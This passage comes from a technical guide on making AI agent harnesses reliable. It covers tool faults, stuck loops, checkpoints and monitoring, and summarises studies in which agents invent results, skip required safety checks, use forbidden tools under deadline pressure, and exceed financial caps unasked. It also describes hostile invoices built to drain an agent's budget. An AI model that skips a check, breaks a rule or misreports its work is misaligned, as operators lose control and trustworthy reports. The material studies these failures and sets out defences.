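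If the invoice agent stopped silently, its operator would get a short report with no sign that it was incomplete. A false claim of refusal is worse, because the operator might not look for the damage. Where the reason to stop emerged only during the run, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool result had already shown the agent that reason.

Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A harness can reduce this kind of damage by confirming that every tool a task needs is working before allowing the first irreversible step.

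### Warning the agent that tools may fail

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents find a new plan after a tool fault. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use simulated tools for travel, shopping, office work and similar purposes. Each fault is either visible, such as an error code, or hidden, such as a negative stock count, and either temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so one retry always clears it. Some tasks have substitute tools, but others have only one route, and the right response to a permanent fault on that route is to stop and report it.

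The researchers ran each faulty task with two prompts. The standard prompt didn't mention faults. In the other, they warned the agent that tools might fail or return unexpected data, and told it to consider whether each result was coherent and usable. They also told it that different combinations of tools might work, and that it should stop and explain if none did. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed, averaged over the four types of fault.

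| Model | No faults | Faults, standard prompt | Faults, warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 26.4% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 31.1% | 40.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5% | 19.0% | 21.9% |

A few sentences of warning in the prompt recovered between a quarter and almost half of the loss for the four strongest models. The warning combined several instructions, so the results don't show which of them helped.

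Even when warned, agents recovered from 81 per cent of visible temporary faults but only 38 per cent of visible permanent ones. They recovered from about 28 per cent of hidden temporary faults and 18 per cent of hidden permanent ones. Agents did best when a single substitute tool could replace the broken one. They wasted more calls on longer tasks with more branches.

Among the six open models in the study, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in completing fault-free tasks, but only 5 points in recovering from faults.

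The warning seems to have worked, whereas Kaynar and colleagues' instruction did not. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on hidden temporary faults rose from 6.8 to 43.3 per cent. The wording may explain part of the difference, since Zhu and colleagues told agents to examine the data, while Kaynar and colleagues only told them not to invent any. The faults also differed, and a negative stock count is easier to spot than a sales table with half its data missing, which can look normal. The invoice agent's prompt should therefore include specific checks, such as comparing the number of orders received with the number expected.

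### Why the three studies report different rates

Kaynar and colleagues always provided another route, so an agent that kept looking could succeed. But in AgentAbstain, an agent that keeps looking for a way to act when it should stop fails the pair. This difference may explain why DeepSeek V4 was the best of four models in the first study, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the weakest of 17 at handling tool failures in AgentAbstain. An agent that rarely gives up suits operators who provide backup tools but is a risk for those who don't.

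Temporary faults were also easier to overcome in ToolMaze, where the first retry always worked. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, each retry had a 50 per cent chance of working, and agents reached the correct answer in 55 to 60 per cent of runs with temporary faults. The 81 per cent in ToolMaze measures only whether the agent got past the fault, even if it later failed the task. It also comes from newer models that had received a warning.

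Only Kaynar and colleagues measured invented results directly, and their average was 17.3 per cent. In AgentAbstain, the agent continued as if nothing were wrong in 19.7 per cent of runs. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because AgentAbstain's figure includes ambiguous and contradictory instructions as well as tool failures, and half the models in Kaynar and colleagues' average are old Llama models.

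None of these rates is a good forecast for another agent. An operator can get a better forecast by adding faults to test batches. For the invoice agent, these might include a time-out, a refusal and an order table with missing rows. The operator can then separately count correct reports, reported failures, silent stops and invented results.

### Substitute routes that skip a check

An agent can also recover from a failure, finish the task and still do harm. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies workflows that include a safety check, such as scanning a file before uploading it or keeping a copy before changing it. If the check fails, the agent may look for a way to reach its goal without it. The upload still works without the scan, so the final result doesn't show that the agent skipped it.

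Suppose the invoice agent must check the list of disputed suppliers before sending an email, but the list is unavailable. The agent could take the address from an old invoice and send the email without checking the list. The supplier would receive it, and the report would look complete. The order of steps can also matter. If an agent changes a file before copying it, the run includes both steps, but the original is lost.

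Ma and colleagues ran seven models on 12 kinds of task. When the service that provided the check failed, agents then dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when faults struck at random. The agent still completed its task in 39 of those 50 cases, so tracking only task completion would have missed most of them. Agents also acted without the required protection in a third of the runs that had no faults.

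The researchers' remedy, called ARGUS, keeps the safety conditions separate from the agent's plan. Software outside the model records which conditions apply to an action and what evidence shows that the agent has met them. It can test a proposed new route on a copy of the data. It checks the conditions again just before each action takes effect, in case a file or a permission has changed. The agent may choose any route that meets the conditions.

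In a test of 864 runs with and without software that blocks unsafe actions, all 97 violations occurred without it. Such software should produce that result by design, so the amount of work the agents still finished is more informative. When the checking service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the software only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if it also explained what was missing and suggested permitted ways to provide it. With the same additions, DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, but the other two models benefited only slightly.

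Agents sometimes look for unauthorised ways around a limit, as Liu and colleagues observed with a required check. If the invoice agent's email tool does the dispute check itself, the tool should therefore refuse to send anything while the dispute list is unavailable, and save a draft for a person to send later.

### Shortage and unsafe choices

Limits on time and resources may make agents more willing to break rules. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a choice between a safe tool and a forbidden one that would complete the same task. Its 979 scenarios simulated dangers in computer security, biology, chemistry and the uncontrolled copying of AI systems. The instructions explained the harm the forbidden tool would cause.

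The safe tool always returned an error. An agent that hadn't used the forbidden tool received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. The six kinds of pressure included approaching deadlines and shrinking resources such as memory, processing power and permitted tool calls, and all six had an effect. Most models rarely used the forbidden tool without these messages. OpenAI's o3, for example, did so in about 2 per cent of scenarios. By the highest level of pressure, models had used it in 46.9 per cent of scenarios on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used it in 79.0 per cent.

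When the researchers asked about the forbidden tools, the models identified them as unsafe in more than 99 per cent of cases on average, so their failures didn't come from ignorance of the rules.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found a similar effect in travel planning, web tasks, general tool use and a medical scenario. They combined strict rules with goals that were hard or impossible to reach within them, such as a ban on flying and a deadline that only a flight could meet. GPT-4o satisfied 71.1 per cent of the rules under low pressure and 54.5 per cent under high pressure. Its success rate rose from 60.9 to 69.0 per cent, because the researchers counted a goal as reached even if the agent broke a rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance with the rules fell from 69.2 to 46.8 per cent, but it also completed fewer tasks, so breaking more rules didn't always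 help agents reach their goals.

Asking GPT-4o to review its own plan for violations didn't help, and neither did repeating the rules more prominently. Jiang and Tang then separated the part of the agent that makes plans from the messages about urgency and failing tools. Under high pressure, Gemini satisfied 55.8 per cent of the rules with this separation and 46.8 per cent without it, while GPT-4o hardly improved.

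Agents can also break rules without such pressure. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models worked in simulated economies. In one condition, nobody asked them to break any rules, but they did so in 10.1 to 29.5 per cent of cases. In one comparison, every model refused a direct request to exceed a cap, but several exceeded it unasked when given a target for returns. Testing agents only with direct requests to break rules can therefore miss violations that ambitious goals produce.

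### From simulated pressure to deployed agents

These experiments are good evidence that an agent's respect for rules depends on its situation, and that a test under easy conditions can be misleading. They are much weaker evidence of how often deployed agents will break rules.

PropensityBench probably overstates how often deployed agents use forbidden tools. In most deployments the safe tool usually works, and an operator can leave the forbidden one out. Whenever an agent gave up, the benchmark sent a more urgent message, for up to 156 turns in total, and it counted a single use of the forbidden tool as a failure. The runs without pressure were much shorter, so part of the increase under pressure may come from having more opportunities to fail.

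But the benchmark could also understate the risk, because its main results come from tools with names that suggested harm, and tools in ordinary business software seldom have such names. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless names but kept the warnings, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent.

Jiang and Tang's experiment can't show whether agents break rules more or less often in real deployments than in simulation. They argue that their results are a lower bound, because real deployments add pressures that a simulation can't reproduce. But they deliberately built tasks in which breaking a rule was the most obvious way to succeed, and real consequences might also make a model more cautious.

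To estimate the risk in a deployment, an operator also needs to know how often the agent will face such a conflict. Suppose the invoice agent's permitted route stays blocked in one batch out of 200 (an illustrative figure), and the agent then breaks a rule 46.9 per cent of the time. About 2 batches in 1,000 would include a violation for this reason. This estimate leaves out violations that happen when every tool is working.

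Operators can also avoid creating the pressure themselves. The invoice agent's prompt shouldn't describe every batch as urgent or treat an unfinished invoice as a failure. If the agent reports that it can't reconcile an invoice within the rules, the harness should record this and let the agent move on, instead of prompting it to try harder.

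## Runs that loop, stall or stop halfway

An agent whose tool keeps failing may invent a result or break a rule, but it may also repeat the same call until something stops it, or wait for an answer that never comes. Some limits end these stuck runs, and others cause them. Stopping a run can also leave work half done, for example when only some of a set of emails have been sent.

### How runs get stuck

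In the simplest stuck run, the agent repeats one call with the same arguments. An unexplained refusal can cause this, and so can a memory limit that removes the record of earlier attempts. A loop that alternates between two actions is harder to notice because each call differs from the one before. If the harness keeps only the latest tool result, the invoice agent might look up an order, open the invoice to compare the amounts, find that the order is no longer in its history, and look it up again. Two agents can also get stuck repeatedly asking each other to clarify their last question.

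Other stuck agents do nothing because they have asked for an approval that nobody gives, or have used up a quota and must wait for it to reset.

| Stuck state | Limit that can cause it | Limit that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Same call repeated | A blocked tool, or a history too short to show earlier attempts | Cap on steps, tokens or money |
| Alternation between two actions | A history too short to hold both results | Cap on steps, tokens or money |
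| Agents answering each other | None | Cap on messages or total spending |
| Waiting for approval | A rule that requires approval | Time limit on the request |
| Waiting for a quota | A rate limit or spending cap | Time limit, if the quota doesn't reset first |

A waiting agent uses no steps, tokens or money, so a time limit is the only limit that can end the wait. A limit on each approval request is better than one on the whole run, since other work can continue. The harness should never treat a request that times out as approved. If nobody approves the invoice agent's email within 30 minutes, for example, the harness can save the draft, return a refusal and let the agent go on to the next invoice.

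The right response to an exhausted quota depends on when it resets. The harness can wait out a limit of two emails a minute, but if a monthly allowance has run out, it should save the work and end the run. The harness should track the reset time itself, because an agent that kept checking would resend its whole history each time.

### Loops with no limit in the code

Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks for building agents and found time-outs and caps on iterations in all of them. But developers can leave a limit out, switch it off or apply it to the wrong part of the program. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for loops left without a working limit in 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, which contained 33.4 million lines of Python.

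Their program, IAL-Scan, analyses code without running it:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, conditions, stored data and limits, so that the same analysis works for eight frameworks.
2. It connects these parts in a graph. The graph includes links that don't appear as ordinary program calls, such as a framework passing control from one agent to another.
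3. It looks for cycles in the graph that can repeat a costly action, such as a model call, or keep adding to the history.
4. It checks whether a fixed limit covers each cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output, such as continuing until the model stops requesting tools, doesn't count as a limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, discards candidates that the code shows to be harmless.

The fourth step requires care because a limit can cover only part of a cycle. Suppose the invoice agent has a cap of 100 steps, and a second model reviews its report and restarts the agent if it finds a fault. The cap limits the steps in each attempt but not the number of attempts. If the reviewer always finds a fault, the agent will reconcile the same batch indefinitely, and each attempt will cost about $3.66 at the illustrative price of $0.40 per million tokens.

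IAL-Scan found 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 74 and confirmed 68 unbounded loops, 91.9 per cent of the total, in 47 projects. The other six loops had a limit that the program missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

| Type of loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or rejected output | 17 |
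| Calling tools for as long as the model requests them | 16 |
| Conversation between agents with no cap on turns | 14 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again | 7 |
| Agents that restart, delegate to or evaluate one another | 5 |

In one of the retry loops, a program called LiteRAG requests a plan from a model and tries to parse it. If the plan is malformed, the program ignores the error and requests another, with no limit on attempts. A sample assistant published by Nvidia has a similar fault. Whenever the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a request for "a real output" to the history and calls the model again, so each call sends slightly more text than the last. Nineteen of the 68 loops could fill the context window by adding to the history like this.

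The 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of the total, but this figure doesn't measure the share of agents that get stuck. Hou and colleagues confirmed the loops by reading the code, without running the projects, so they don't know how often the loops occur in use. A model usually produces a readable plan after a few attempts. On the other hand, IAL-Scan missed seven loops that the researchers found by checking what two other methods had reported. The study also excludes agents that make no progress in ways that can't be seen in the code, such as one that rewords the same search 500 times before it reaches a high cap.

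The results also vary with the language model in the last step. In two further runs on the same candidates, GPT-5.5 kept only 64 of the 68 confirmed loops in one run and 60 in the other. An operator could instead ask an ordinary coding agent to look for unbounded loops. OpenAI's Codex, with three minutes per project, found 50 of the 68, but it raised 140 alerts and used 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan.

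Hou and colleagues recommend limiting the number of steps in every run, setting caps and time-outs on retries, and limiting the size of the history. An operator can test whether these limits work by making a tool fail every time in a trial run and checking that the run ends. A spending cap on the account that pays for the model is a useful backup because it covers every loop in the code, including those nobody has found.

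### The $47,000 loop

The best-known report of such a loop is the $47,000 case that opens Ye and Tan's paper. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), it comes from a company called GetOnStack, which had four agents researching market data. One agent asked another for help, and the second asked the first for clarification. The exchange continued for 11 days before anyone noticed.

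Several publications have repeated the story, but they don't independently confirm it. Ye and Tan cite a November 2025 article in Tech Startups. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, writes that the story had appeared on Medium, a site for self-published articles, before Tech Startups picked it up. ZenML bases its summary on GetOnStack's own account and warns that it is partly a product pitch, since GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent such failures.

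The figures are also incomplete. ZenML lists weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658 and leave $21,342 of the $47,000 total unexplained. The total is therefore best treated as a company's claim about its own system.

The mechanism is much more believable than the exact bill, since Hou and colleagues found 14 conversations between agents with no cap on turns. A simple weekly spending cap of $250, about twice the system's first-week cost, would have stopped it in the second week.

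### Matching repeated calls

A cap ends a loop only after the agent has wasted the rest of its budget. Lin and colleagues found that agents tend to recognise late that a run is failing. The harness should therefore check for repetition itself. A common method is to keep a list of the most recent tool calls, called a sliding window, and count how many use the same tool with the same arguments.

Suppose the invoice agent is trying to match invoice 18 to an order, and the harness raises an alarm when the same call appears three times in the last 10. The call numbers are illustrative.

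| Call | Action | Times in the last 10 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Look up order 4471 | 1 |
| 22 | Open invoice 18 | 1 |
| 23 | Look up order 4471 | 2 |
| 24 | Open invoice 18 | 2 |
| 25 | Look up order 4471 | 3 (alarm) |

A detector that compared each call only with the previous one would miss this alternation. If an agent immediately retries a single call, the alarm comes at the third attempt, which still allows the one or two retries that make sense after a temporary fault.

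The window also determines the longest cycle that the harness can detect. If the agent repeats a cycle of *L* different calls, the third occurrence of a call comes 2*L* calls after the first. Both must fall within the window, so for a window of *w* calls and a threshold of *k* occurrences,

(*k* − 1) × *L* + 1 ≤ *w*

A window of 10 calls and a threshold of 3 can catch cycles of up to four calls. Catching a five-call cycle requires a window of 11, but a larger window also flags more harmless repetition, such as an agent rereading its list of results every few invoices.

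Checking on a slow job causes false alarms. If the invoice agent is converting a folder of scanned pages and checks the job's status every minute, the third check triggers the alarm even though the job is 70 per cent finished. Comparing the results as well as the calls would prevent this if the status includes a percentage, but not if it is always "running". A better solution is a tool that waits until the job ends and returns one result, which also saves money. With 250,000 tokens of history, ten status checks make the model process 2.5 million tokens, over a quarter of what the agent's whole run normally takes.

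The method misses repetition if the agent changes its arguments slightly. An agent that searches for "Acme Ltd 4471", then "ACME Limited order 4471" and then "Acme 04471" has made three different calls, even if the harness ignores capital letters and spaces. A similarity rule loose enough to match these searches would also match the invoice agent's legitimate lookups of orders 4471 and 4472, which differ by only one digit. Counting failed results works better here, because all three searches return no match for the same invoice.

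### Measuring progress

Checking whether the agent has finished anything recently is a more direct test of whether a run is stuck than looking for repeated calls. The harness can reuse the ten-step rule for extending the invoice agent's budget and raise an alarm if 10 steps pass without a new row in the results table. This catches runs that keep rewording the same search as well as those that repeat it exactly.

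The count must be hard to increase without doing the work. A row should count only if it covers a new invoice and gives either a valid order number or a reason for having none. Giving a reason counts as progress because the agent can then move on to the next invoice.

The alarm threshold should be based on successful runs. If the agent takes at most eight steps between finished invoices in 99 per cent of those runs, for example, an alarm at 10 steps would interrupt few runs that would have succeeded.

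Other tasks have no such count. A coding agent may have to break several tests before it can repair the program, and a research agent may read for 30 steps before it writes anything. For these agents, a long gap is a reason to review the run before deciding whether to stop it. An agent that judges its own work also needs a limit on revisions. In an experiment by Ye and Tan on 24 crisis communication tasks, one agent with no limits kept evaluating its work and never submitted anything. It completed the same task when it had a limit on iterations and a defined standard of quality.

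The harness can respond to an alarm without ending the run. It can first tell the agent that three searches have found no match and that it should list the invoice for a person to handle. If the agent keeps searching, the harness can block further searches for that invoice. If the agent also gets stuck on the next few invoices, the problem is probably in the database or the agent, and the harness should wind down the run.

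### Hostile inputs that use up a budget

Someone outside the company can also cause a loop deliberately. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who can't change the agent's code but can send it ordinary material, such as a document, a web address or a support ticket. This material can influence what the agent looks up, what errors it encounters and whether it considers the task finished. For example, a forged invoice could keep giving the agent reasons to look for more documents. Sending the invoice costs the attacker almost nothing, while the operator pays for every step the agent takes. Hou and colleagues only describe what an attacker could do; they didn't carry out any attacks.

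A spending cap prevents an enormous bill, but an attacker can still use up the budget that legitimate work needs. Suppose the invoice agent handles 100 batches a month at $3.66 each, with a monthly cap of $500 (all figures are illustrative). A hostile invoice that drives a batch to its 40-million-token limit raises that batch's cost to $16. Thirty-one such batches use $496, and the agent then stops reconciling invoices for all suppliers until the next month. A forger might prefer this outcome, because an overworked clerk may check invoices less carefully.

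Raising the cap only makes the attack cost the operator more. Limiting how much any one sender can use is better. The harness could allow five steps per invoice and pass anything unfinished to a person, so a hostile invoice would waste five steps without affecting the rest of the batch. Each registered supplier could also have a daily allowance. Unregistered senders should share one small allowance, because an attacker can easily create new addresses.

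### When to start winding down

If the harness stops an agent exactly at its cap, the agent has no tokens left to report what it has done. The wind-down therefore has to start earlier. Suppose the harness stops the invoice agent at 400,000 new tokens, the largest step takes 30,000 and the final report takes 15,000 (all figures are illustrative). The wind-down should start at

400,000 − 30,000 − 15,000 = 355,000 tokens

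The calculation includes the largest step because the harness can check usage only between steps. At 354,999 tokens, it would still let the agent begin an ordinary step, which could bring the total to 384,999 and leave just enough for the report. A normal run ends at about 300,000 tokens and never reaches the wind-down.

The largest step in the operator's log is only an estimate of the largest possible one. The operator can set a firm limit of 30,000 tokens per step by capping each response at 20,000 and the tool results in each step at 10,000. If three subagents share the budget, the reserve has to cover a step for each of them, or 90,000 tokens. The wind-down then starts at 400,000 − 90,000 − 15,000 = 295,000 tokens.

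The reserve must be much larger if the cap also counts resent history. With 300,000 tokens of history, the last ordinary step would process up to 330,000 tokens and the report another 345,000, so the reserve must be 675,000 tokens. The same method works for a time limit. If a run is limited to 60 minutes, the slowest step takes five minutes and the report takes two, the wind-down should start after 53 minutes.

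Once the wind-down starts, the harness instructs the agent not to start anything new and blocks any call that would open another invoice or send an email. Blocking these calls takes less compute than removing the tools from the prompt, because removing them could make the cached text unusable.

The report should list what the agent has finished, what remains, and any action whose outcome is unknown. The harness can fill in most of this from its own records, so the agent needs to add only what they don't contain, such as why it suspects a supplier has billed twice. If the agent fails to write its part, the harness can still send the rest.

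### Saving enough to resume

A wind-down helps only if the harness knows that the run is about to end. A power failure gives no warning, and neither does an operating system that kills a program for using too much memory. The harness therefore needs to save a checkpoint, a record from which the run can continue, throughout the run. For the invoice agent, it should do so after every finished invoice and both before and after every email. The checkpoint should contain:

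- the original task and the operator's rules, word for word
- the status of every invoice
- approved emails, with a record of whether the agent has sent each one
- questions that suppliers haven't yet answered
- the tokens and money used so far
- the reason for the stop, if there is one

The harness should store the checkpoint outside the agent's container, so it survives if the container fails. A new run can then start from the checkpoint without the old history, as after a context reset. If the invoice agent stopped after 40 of 60 invoices, the new run needs only the rules, the table of results and the remaining 20 invoices.

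Automatic resumption can create another loop. If the agent stopped because the database kept rejecting its queries, restarting it from the same point will probably fail the same way. If every restart comes with a new budget, no cap covers the whole cycle, which is the fault IAL-Scan looks for. The harness should count the restarts, apply one overall budget to all of them, and wait for a person if two in a row complete no invoices.

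### Tool calls that half-complete

A checkpoint records what the harness knows, but after a time-out the harness may not know whether an action, such as sending an email, took effect. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish four faults of this kind:

- The action takes effect, but the confirmation never arrives.
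- The action takes effect, but the system continues to show the old data for a while.
- Only part of the action takes effect, such as a new invoice record with no amount.
- The action fails because another program has changed the same data in the meantime.

A simulation tested a remedy on two tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. A Gemini Flash-Lite model attempted each task 25 times under each condition, for 300 runs in total. The share of calls that timed out after taking effect was 5 per cent at the low fault level, 20 per cent at the medium level and 35 per cent at the high level. The other three faults also became more common at each level.

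One version of the agent had instructions to retry immediately after an error, without checking anything. In the other version, software around the tool checked after every unclear result whether the action had already taken effect. The software repeated the action only if the check showed that it had not, and it waited and checked again if the check was inconclusive. It also attached an idempotency key to each action, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the receiving system can ignore duplicates.

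| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, immediate retry | Runs with duplicates, check first | Successful runs, immediate retry | Successful runs, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome message | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Welcome message | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Welcome message | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
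| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Checking first reduced duplicates in all six comparisons, and the reduction was statistically significant in four. The invoice results show why an operator should count duplicates separately from successes. At the high fault level, the agent that retried immediately ended with correct records in 96 per cent of runs, but it had repeated an action in 76 per cent.

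The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit for a typical agent. Mansoor and colleagues told the weaker version not to check, whereas an agent without that instruction might sometimes check on its own. The higher fault levels are also far worse than most operators would tolerate in a working system. Even at the low level, where 25 runs produced no duplicates, the true rate of duplicates could be as high as 11 per cent.

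Checks can also fail. If a system still shows old data, a check can indicate that an action hasn't taken effect when it has, and the software then repeats the action. An incomplete check causes the opposite mistake. For example, a check that tests only whether an invoice record exists, not whether its amount is correct, will accept an incomplete record. The operator has to write a suitable check for each action because a call alone doesn't give the software enough information to determine what the result should be.

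A separate test suggests that checking matters more than retrying. With the welcome message at the medium fault level, agents that retried immediately succeeded in about 58 per cent of runs, compared with about 72 per cent for agents that checked and then retried and about 80 per cent for agents that checked but never retried. Mansoor and colleagues consider the last two results comparable. An operator can therefore reasonably forbid retries for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and have a person deal with any call that the check can't confirm.

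### Resuming in the middle of sending emails

Suppose the invoice agent has six approved emails to send, and the machine running the harness loses power just after the fourth goes out. The email tool saves the status "sending" before it sends each email and "sent" after the mail server confirms it. When the machine restarts, the harness compares the saved statuses with the outbox.

| Email | Saved status | In the outbox? | What the harness does |
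|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Sent | Yes | Skips them |
| 4 | Sending | Yes | Changes the status to "sent" |
| 5–6 | Approved | No | Sends them after a final check |

Without the "sending" status, the fourth email would look the same as the fifth and sixth, and the supplier would receive it twice. If the harness doesn't find the fourth email in the outbox, it should wait and look again, because the outbox may be slow to update. If the email is still missing, the harness can send it with the same key. If the harness can't read the outbox, it should leave this email to a person and continue with the others.

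A key prevents duplicates only if it stays the same when the agent resumes. Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs from the agent, the type of action, its content and the time period. For an email, this could fail after a long stop, because the time period has changed and the resumed agent may word the message differently. Either change produces a new key, so the agent sends the email again. A key built from the invoice number and the purpose, such as "invoice 42, first query about the amount", stays the same. An ordinary mail server may not check such keys, so the email tool needs its own list of the keys it has used.

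The harness should send the saved text of each email instead of asking the agent to write it again, because the person approved that text. It should also recheck the list of disputed suppliers just before sending, since a dispute may have begun while the agent was stopped. If the purchase order has changed or the supplier has already replied, the approval no longer applies, and the invoice needs another review.

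An operator can test this before deployment by directing the emails to a test mailbox and interrupting the harness at random points in 100 trial batches. After each batch resumes, every supplier should have exactly one email per query. The operator should also deliberately interrupt the harness between sending an email and recording it, because random interruptions may miss so short an interval.

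## Monitoring limits and changing them safely

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes, made that March and April, that lowered the quality of work by its coding agent, Claude Code. The changes limited how much the agent reasoned, how much of its earlier reasoning it could see and how much it could write. Anthropic needed weeks to trace users' complaints to these changes.

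| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning removed from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Quicker, cheaper restarts | A fault removed reasoning on every later turn |
| No more than 25 words between tool calls | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

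At high effort, the agent sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Anthropic added notices and a selector so that users could raise the effort again, but most kept the new default. The company restored the old one after 34 days.

The fault in the memory change was more serious. The agent's earlier reasoning normally stays in the history, so later calls include the reasons for its edits. Anthropic meant to save money by removing old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's pause and the provider's cached copy had expired. Instead, the software removed all but the latest block of reasoning at every request for the rest of the session. The agent continued without the reasons for its earlier decisions, and users saw it repeat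 itself and choose odd tools. The repeated removals also prevented the provider from reusing cached text. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected, so the change probably increased token use.

The word limit was an instruction in the prompt, which also asked for final answers of at most 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed the 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and a drop on one evaluation among several could partly be chance. But restoring the old prompt had little downside, so there was no reason to wait for better evidence.

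The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build agents. An operator's agent can therefore get worse even when the operator has changed nothing. Operators can reduce this risk by setting the reasoning effort themselves and staying on one version of the harness until they have tested the next one.

### Why the decline was hard to see

The changes affected different users at different times, and two were in effect together from 26 March to 7 April. A user who checked on 8 April whether restoring high effort had helped could still have encountered the memory fault, which lasted two more days. The fault occurred only in sessions left idle for over an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) writes that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spent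 more time in them than in new ones.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Some staff were using a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the memory fault hard to reproduce. The fault had passed code reviews by people and software and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

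Random variation between runs makes small declines hard to detect, even on a fixed set of tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each on the 500 software faults of SWE-bench Verified without changing any settings. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero didn't remove the variation.

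Suppose an agent's benchmark score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, which is typical of their results. If a change lowers the agent's average score by 3 points, comparing one run before the change with one run after it has only about a 29 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant fall. With four runs before and four after, the chance is about 80 per cent.

The agent also kept working throughout, so there was no crash to investigate. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who said that people can notice and correct poor work in a conversation, but that in an automated process it may stay hidden until three tasks later. The article also describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't verify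 all of her claims, but the symptoms match. Ordinary software can measure this kind of shift without anyone judging the work.

### What to record for each run

Operators can learn little about the quality of an agent's work from the number of runs it finishes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an independent test accepted only 44 per cent of it.

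Suppose the operator of the invoice agent lowers its reasoning effort after the second week (all figures are illustrative).

| Week | Batches completed | Tokens per batch | Order lookups per invoice | Errors in 300 checked invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 9.1 million | 1.4 | 9 |
| 2 | 98% | 9.2 million | 1.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 98% | 7.7 million | 1.1 | 21 |
| 4 | 99% | 7.6 million | 1.1 | 24 |

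The errors have more than doubled, and the fall in lookups suggests that this is because the agent has stopped double-checking doubtful orders. An operator who looks only at completed batches and tokens would miss this and conclude that the change had saved about 17 per cent with no drawback.

An operator should be able to tell from a run's record which limit affected the run and how. The harness should write the record, because an agent that has lost part of its history can't report what it lost.

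| What to record | Illustrative entry | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Versions of the model, harness and prompt, and every limit | Which change came before a decline |
| Limit reached and use at the stop | Token cap, 40.2 million, 52 of 60 invoices done | A cap that stops healthy runs |
| Refusals | Three emails to an unregistered address | A missing permission or an attack |
| Retries | Six, all to the order database | A failing tool |
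| Compactions | Two, one of which failed | Lost history |
| Waiting time | 25 minutes for an approval | A slow approver rather than a slow agent |
| Check of the result | Five invoices checked by a clerk, one wrong | Falling quality |

The record should distinguish a result that nobody checked from one that passed a check. Otherwise, quality will seem to improve whenever the clerk is away. The record should also identify which version of the report the clerk checked, because the agent may have changed it afterwards.

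The clerk should check a random sample of all runs, because degraded runs often look normal. The clerk can also check a separate sample of suspicious runs, such as those with a failed compaction, but the operator shouldn't combine the two error rates.

### Standards for agent records

Most of these items are easy to collect. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, typical logs record every model call, tool call, and memory read or write, along with totals for steps, tokens, errors and delays.

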